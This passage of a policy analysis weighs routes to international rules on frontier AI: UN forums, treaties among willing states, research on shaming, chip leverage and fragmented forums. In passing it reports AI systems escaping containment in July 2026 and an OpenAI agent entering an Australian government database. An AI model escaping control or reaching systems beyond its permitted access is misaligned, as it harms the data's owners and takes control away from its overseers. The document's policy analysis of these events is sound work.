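The Security Council is the only forum that could bind the United States and China without a treaty. It used this kind of power in 2004, when it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI and biological weapons would fit Amodei's first proposal, but it would need the consent of all five permanent members.

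A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over a country's objections but cannot force that country to comply. The vote on the scientific panel went ahead despite American objections because it imposed no obligations on American companies. If the Assembly were to vote on opening treaty talks, the United States would probably pressure supporters as it did supporters of the shipping charge.

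The G20 works by consensus, but when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could try the same with a text on frontier AI, though this would leave out the country where most of the developers are. Otherwise, Britain would have to propose wording weak enough for the United States to accept.

### A treaty among willing states

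An invitation-only conference attracts campaigners for the same reason Ottawa did, because it avoids both the veto and the consensus rule. The effect of a treaty made this way would depend on how well its members could check compliance. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If every country except those two joined, the treaty's inspectors would have access to about a tenth of that computing power.

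The proposals differ in how much this matters.

| Proposal | What members would promise | What they could check without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | To tell one another about serious AI incidents | Attacks on their own networks, and reports that EU law requires from developers |
| Conditional safety treaty | To oversee large training runs and pause dangerous ones | Their own data centres, and American and Chinese models after release |
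| Ban on superintelligence | To stop training far below the level of today's leading models | Chips on their own territory, and sales by their own suppliers |

An agreement to report AI incidents would need the least verification. Governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and both superpowers joined. Willing states could start with a shared definition of an incident and a common register. The United States might cooperate, since it has already dealt with China on the subject. The agreement would help governments respond to an AI system's escape but would not prevent one.

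The conditional safety treaty comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a version that would require audits of the model, its security and the developer's management when training exceeds a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments that doubt the danger could sign, because the strictest measures would apply only if the institutes found evidence of it.

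The institutes would need access to a model while its developer was still training it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release, but only under voluntary arrangements. If the United States did not join the treaty, the institutes could issue a finding about a model in California but could not order its developer to pause. The treaty would bind Google DeepMind's work in London and Mistral's in Paris, but the companies could move that work elsewhere, as with a British ban.

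The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require advanced chips to be kept in monitored facilities. The draft is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Miotti's coalition of middle powers would have to rely on pressure instead, and its strongest means of pressure would be control over the machines and parts that chipmakers need.

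The countries with that control are already choosing other partners. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, bringing it to 24 signatories. A month later, 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Members of either group can still join a safety treaty, but a Dutch government that had just agreed to secure chip supplies with Washington would find it awkward to cut those supplies off.

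Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons looks modest beside these proposals, but it would be hard to verify whether or not the great powers joined. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 but never created an inspectorate, and talks on one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Testing a model's knowledge of biology is easier than finding a secret laboratory, provided the testers have access to the model.

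Willing states could also build the means of verification first and wait for the great powers. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its members still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected every North Korean test. An institute that became expert at testing models and tracking chips might be similarly useful before any AI treaty took effect. But a training run produces nothing like the seismic waves that let stations in other countries detect an underground explosion. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

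## Which conditions for success frontier AI meets

The outcomes of earlier campaigns depended on more than whether inspectors could check compliance with a rule. The table compares the cases on the conditions that recur in their histories. The target is the United States unless the row names another, and the entries are rough judgments.

| Campaign | Leverage abroad | Visible victims | Easy to define and check | Cost of complying | Could the target retaliate? | Result for the target state | Result for firms |
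|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian forests, 1993–2001 (British Columbia) | Buyers could cancel orders | Felled forest, no injured people | Yes | Moderate | Hardly | Stricter forestry standards | Limits on clearcuts |
| Landmines, 1992–97 | Reputation only | Yes | Yes | Low for most armies | Yes, but had little reason to | Stayed out, but hardly used mines for decades | Legal trade nearly ended |
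| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | None over the main military powers | Hard to identify | No | High | Yes, and can block consensus | No treaty | A Google pledge, later dropped |
| Data transfers, 2013–23 | EU could stop transfers | Few identifiable | Partly | High | Yes, but negotiated | Some limits on surveillance | Meta fined, transfers continued |
| Clearview AI, since 2021 | None without European assets | People in the photographs | Yes | High | No, but could ignore fines | No change | No fines reported paid |
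| Swiss climate case, 2020–24 (Switzerland) | A court with weak penalties | Older women in heatwaves | Partly | Moderate | No, but could disregard the ruling | Little change so far | No direct effect |
| EU charge on airlines, 2012 | Access to EU airports | Spread worldwide | Yes | Low | Yes, and passed a law to block it | No concession | Long-haul flights exempt |
| Shipping framework, 2025–26 | Majority vote | Spread worldwide | Yes | Moderate | Yes, and threatened to | No concession | No global charge yet |
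| EU rules on frontier AI, since 2021 | Access to EU market | Few so far | Partly | Low beside training costs | Yes, and threatened tariffs | No federal law yet | More testing and records |
| Superintelligence bans, since 2024 | Little | None yet | No | Very high | Yes | No ban | No effect |
| Frontier AI at summits and the UN, since 2023 | None without American consent | Few so far | Not agreed | Depends on the rule | Yes, and has a veto | No binding rule | Voluntary promises |

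The airline charge failed even though it came to only a few euros per passenger, because China and the United States could retaliate against European companies. British Columbia had no comparable way to retaliate against German and British timber buyers. The landmine campaign had almost no leverage over Washington, but it was asking the American military to give up something it could mostly do without.

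Eleven cases cannot show which condition matters most, partly because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, landmines had obvious victims and were easy to define and give up, while autonomous weapons are the opposite in all three respects.

### Studies of many countries

Researchers have studied foreign pressure across far more countries, mostly pressure over human rights. They usually study shaming, which means publicly condemning a government to make it change.

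Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), compared Reuters reports of more than 400 human rights organisations criticising governments between 1992 and 2004 with how far about 130 states respected basic rights such as freedom from torture. According to OpenGlobalRights' summary, *Shaming and blaming*, this criticism did not improve rights on its own. Rights improved when local groups were also present or, above all, when other governments, international bodies or individuals abroad also applied pressure. Strong outside pressure helped even where no local group existed.

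This supports the third step of the boomerang, in which foreign allies get someone powerful to act. But the study measured abuses such as torture, and more than half of the states in it were poorer countries, so it provides little evidence of how a rich democracy responds to demands that it regulate its companies. An American AI campaign has plenty of local groups but lacks foreign governments willing to press Washington, which was the more important factor.

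Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), found a gloomier result in data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted criticism from Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN's human rights commission, and looked at each country's record afterwards. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but torture and disappearances continued or increased. She suggests that leaders can pass an election law more easily than they can control police and prison guards. Some leaders also used violence to offset the elections they had conceded. Democracies did no better after criticism than other governments.

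The improvement in political rights was not statistically significant in Hafner-Burton's simplest models, though it was clearer three years after the criticism. She tried to correct for how critics choose their targets, but warned that the correction was unreliable for violence. The United States and Britain were among the ten countries Amnesty criticised most in 2000 despite scoring well on both of her measures, so there was little room for the data to show improvement in such countries.

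Her warning about substitution may still apply to AI companies. A developer could respond to critics by publishing a better safety report, which costs little, while taking more risks with models that outsiders never see.

### Backlash, and an experiment on Americans

The political scientist Rochelle Terman attributes many failures of shaming to the relationship between critic and target. Her essay for Public Seminar draws on cross-national data, survey experiments and a study of the campaign against stoning in Iran. A government takes criticism from an ally seriously because it wants to keep the relationship, but allies avoid criticising each other for the same reason. Rivals criticise freely, but a leader who defies them gains support at home, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

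Western donors threatened to cut aid to Uganda over a harsh anti-homosexuality bill, and President Museveni signed it in 2014. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, a review of Terman's book, Keen (2025) repeats a Ugandan journalist's view that Museveni signed because President Obama had threatened him publicly. Terman also tested Americans' reactions to human rights criticism and found that they mostly approved of it unless it was aimed at the United States, in which case it made them less willing to campaign for the rights in question.

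A different experiment on Americans had a more hopeful result. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25%. They randomly varied how much of the promised cut the government delivered and whether other countries condemned the government.

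| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism mattered when the government had partly kept its promise. Voters already disliked inaction and saw little wrong with full compliance, but they were unsure how to judge partial compliance. Criticism of the 5% cut reduced approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In follow-up experiments, criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries. An apology reduced the overall loss of approval from 22 points to 8, while a defiant reply barely changed opinion.

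The promise may explain why these Americans did not rally round their government as Terman's respondents did. Criticising a country for breaking its word is easier to accept than telling it what to value. But the experiment showed the foreign criticism to half the respondents, whereas many voters would never hear about it, and all the respondents were judging an imaginary policy. The result is the most direct evidence about a rich democracy, but it concerns public approval, which does not always change what a government does.

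Bloodgood and Clough (2017) simulated the boomerang on a computer, using organisations that held different positions on the same issue and sought influence in several states at once. The organisations had to form networks to change a state's policy, but doing so made them more likely to collapse. A simulation only works out the consequences of rules its designers chose, so the finding needs testing on real campaigns, and the model contains nothing specific to rich democracies. The finding is still a reasonable warning for a small group such as ControlAI that campaigns in several countries at once.

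### Few companies, large markets and scarce chips

The EU's rules for the largest AI models cover perhaps 5 to 15 developers, whereas more than 4,000 companies joined the Safe Harbour scheme for European data. With so few developers, a regulator with power over a market can question every one, and campaigners can practise accountability politics by comparing each company's conduct with its published safety plan. The evidence that such pressure produces information is fairly good, since most leading developers signed the EU's code and the AI Office obtained documents after the summer's escapes. But no foreign regulator has yet visibly changed how a company trains a frontier model.

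Small numbers make boycotts less useful and retaliation more likely, since any large fine will fall on a famous American company.

Public criticism probably works best on companies that have only partly kept their promises, as it did on governments in the Paris experiment. Tingley and Tomz cite research in which companies won goodwill by taking partial steps on the environment, then lost some of it when campaign groups criticized them. PauseAI's letter about Google's late safety report criticized a partly kept promise. A developer that has promised nothing, or that rejects regulation outright, has less to lose from such a letter.

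AI developers want European customers, which gives the EU leverage, though European businesses also need the models. Control over chipmaking equipment would give more leverage, because a company can leave Europe but can't train a frontier model without advanced chips. The US has pressed other governments to restrict sales of this equipment to China, which shows that such controls are feasible. No supplier country has tried them against American developers, so the case for using them this way rests only on the developers' dependence on chips.

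Trade pressure can also harm diplomacy. In research described by UC San Diego, rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to consider trade measures tied to climate performance legitimate. Other countries saw them as less legitimate and as a greater risk to cooperation. If the same is true of AI, a campaign for chip sanctions could lose votes it needs in the UN General Assembly.

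### Rivalry with China

A country that slowed its AI developers while others did not might fall behind. This weakens the case for national bans and favours narrow agreements between rival powers that would help both, such as notifying each other of AI incidents.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected the countries leading in AI to be among the most opposed to global rules. They describe a proposal to divide military AI into separate treaties, on subjects such as testing standards and liability, so that a power that rejected one could still join another. There is modest historical support for this. An American-led climate partnership in Asia obtained non-binding commitments from governments outside the Kyoto Protocol, but only some scholars think it helped. Deals between the United States and China on AI have also been narrow,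 and it is too early to know whether they change what either side does.

Terman's findings suggest that Chinese complaints about American AI would carry little weight in Washington and could help companies portray safety rules as a gift to Beijing. Complaints from America's allies would be more persuasive, but those allies have a strong reason to stay quiet. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), which uses data from the UN's reviews of members' human rights records, finds that governments decide whom to condemn partly by how sensitive the issue is for the target, and the United States treats AI as vital to its economy and security. Terman told the University of Chicago that leaders who want results must be willing to risk security or economic benefits, which few did over the shipping framework.

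### Fast progress and slow treaties

The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. They expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more than governments do.

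Even the landmine treaty, one of the quickest, took fourteen months to be signed after Canada's invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, AI could reliably complete hacking tasks about seven times as long after fourteen months.

This condition favours officials who already have powers, as Italy's privacy regulator did when it won quick changes from OpenAI. It also favours rules that can be revised without starting again. Cihon and colleagues suggest scheduled renegotiation, expiry clauses, and agreements that governments can extend one part at a time. There is strong evidence that treaties are slow, but less that flexible rules can keep up with AI. The AI Act's adjustable computing threshold will be an early test.

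Fast progress has helped campaigners in one respect. After the escapes in July, politicians in several countries took up the subject within weeks.

### A disputed danger

Shaming tends to fail when the target does not accept that it did anything wrong. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman gives the example of Western governments condemning Uganda and Nigeria over gay rights, which neither government recognised. American officials similarly deny that fears of losing control of AI justify global rules. A campaign that begins with human extinction asks them to accept both the danger and the need for global rules at once.

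Existing law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, so campaigners can tie demands for containing and monitoring AI agents to it, as the landmine campaign tied its ban to the duty to spare civilians. The July attack on Hugging Face also gave campaigners a victim that confirmed what had happened, although a company does not move an audience the way a landmine survivor does.

Disagreement about the danger makes information politics more valuable, because test results and incident reports can settle some of the argument. But it also makes a ban on superintelligence harder to win, because the main justification for a ban is a harm that has not happened. Governments sometimes act early, as they did when they banned blinding lasers, but the armies concerned saw little need for those weapons. Many British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement without waiting for proof. Ministers,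 who would have to accept the downsides of a ban, have not supported one.

### Models that never leave the company

European leverage comes from control over sales, so it is weakest while a developer uses a new model only internally. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that period.

American law is better placed than foreign law to address risks from AI companies' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 already covers these risks, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Employees can also report what they see. A European regulator could still require a company to improve containment throughout its operations as a condition of selling its existing models in Europe, but nobody has tested that approach.

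The logical case for campaigning at home is strong here, since a foreign official has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. But no jurisdiction has much experience with such rules. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act. The problem will grow because companies are giving AI more of the research that produces the next models.

### Does going abroad evade a democratic decision?

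Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with a power that California's constitution gives its elected governor. His supporters can reasonably ask why the losing side should get similar rules from European officials whom no American elected. The objection is stronger when campaigners want foreign governments to impose sanctions until Congress gives in. The sanctions would hurt American voters over a policy that their representatives had rejected, and those voters could not remove the foreign officials responsible.

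Much campaign work happens out of public view. Hall and colleagues describe human rights campaigners who have turned from lobbying governments to cooperating informally with the independent experts who interpret treaties. The campaigners often rely on professional friendships formed before the experts took office. Independent experts also drafted the EU's code for AI developers and sit on the new scientific panels, so safety groups have the same opportunity. Pallas's worry about accountability applies here too.

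Campaigners can reply that the EU decides what companies may sell to Europeans, and that its parliament and governments are as entitled to do that as California's governor is to veto a bill. They can also argue that people outside the United States have an interest in the decision. For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, and Australians cannot vote for Congress. A treaty would not bypass Americans either, since the Senate would normally have to approve it by a two-thirds vote.

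The claim that the decision at home was not really democratic is less convincing. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor's veto is part of the system. AI companies have spent heavily on elections, but safety groups have wealthy donors too. Campaigners who accept a political process only when they win will find it hard to defend the laws they later pass. Their opponents also lobby in Brussels and threaten foreign governments, but this shows only that both sides seek influence abroad.

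The objection is therefore much stronger against coercion than against persuasion. Foreign evidence, rules tested abroad and an invitation to sign a treaty all leave the choice with American voters. A European rule for the European market does too, even if companies choose to follow it everywhere, because Congress can still pass its own law.

Opponents will use the charge of foreign interference whether or not it is fair. Aloisi (2024), another review of Terman's book, recounts the campaign for Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman facing death by stoning for adultery in 2002. Foreign campaigners spread incorrect information about the case. Nigerian activists accused of helping them suffered reprisals and asked for the pressure to stop. American safety groups are much less vulnerable, but critics could easily attack a London organisation for lobbying Congress for a ban. Foreign allies would do better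 to let the American groups decide when outside pressure is useful.

### The cost of many forums

By late 2026, campaigners on frontier AI could take their case to Sacramento, Albany, Washington, Brussels, the G7, the G20, the AI summits and several parts of the UN. Political scientists disagree about whether this overlap helps. Alter and Meunier treat as an open question whether a web of partly overlapping agreements strengthens or undermines international rules.

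The environmental treaties that Cihon and colleagues studied illustrate the dangers. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments were trying to limit greenhouse gases under other agreements, but took nearly thirty years to amend the protocol. Negotiators of environmental treaties also avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A treaty that relied on chip sanctions might face the same problem.

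Each extra forum takes money and staff. Governments and companies with large budgets can send people to every meeting, while a small campaign group or a poor country has to choose which to attend. Charter school advocates in the United States faced this limit, and Bloodgood and Clough's simulated organisations sometimes collapsed. The AI industry has met British ministers far more often than ControlAI has, which suggests that the industry would benefit more from a longer list of venues.

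Companies and governments can also use a weaker rule in one place to lower the standard in another, as New York did when it cut back the RAISE Act. California, New York and the EU's code now set different deadlines for reporting incidents, though a company can meet all of them by following the shortest. Their different definitions of an incident are a bigger problem, because an event that counts in one place may go unreported in another.

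Cihon and colleagues warn that if a single world body governed AI, lobbyists would need to capture only one institution, and its public failure could discredit better proposals for years. Such a body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate, and the United States has since left twice. Several smaller forums are less likely to fail all at once. The EU's shipping charge, for example, stayed in place when talks on a global one stalled.

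Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to remain fragmented, and wanted someone to monitor whether the separate efforts were compatible. A common definition of a serious AI incident would be a modest first step. Each forum could keep its own powers, and a developer would report the same facts to all of them. Bengio asked the Security Council for such a definition in September, and by early December governments had not agreed on one.
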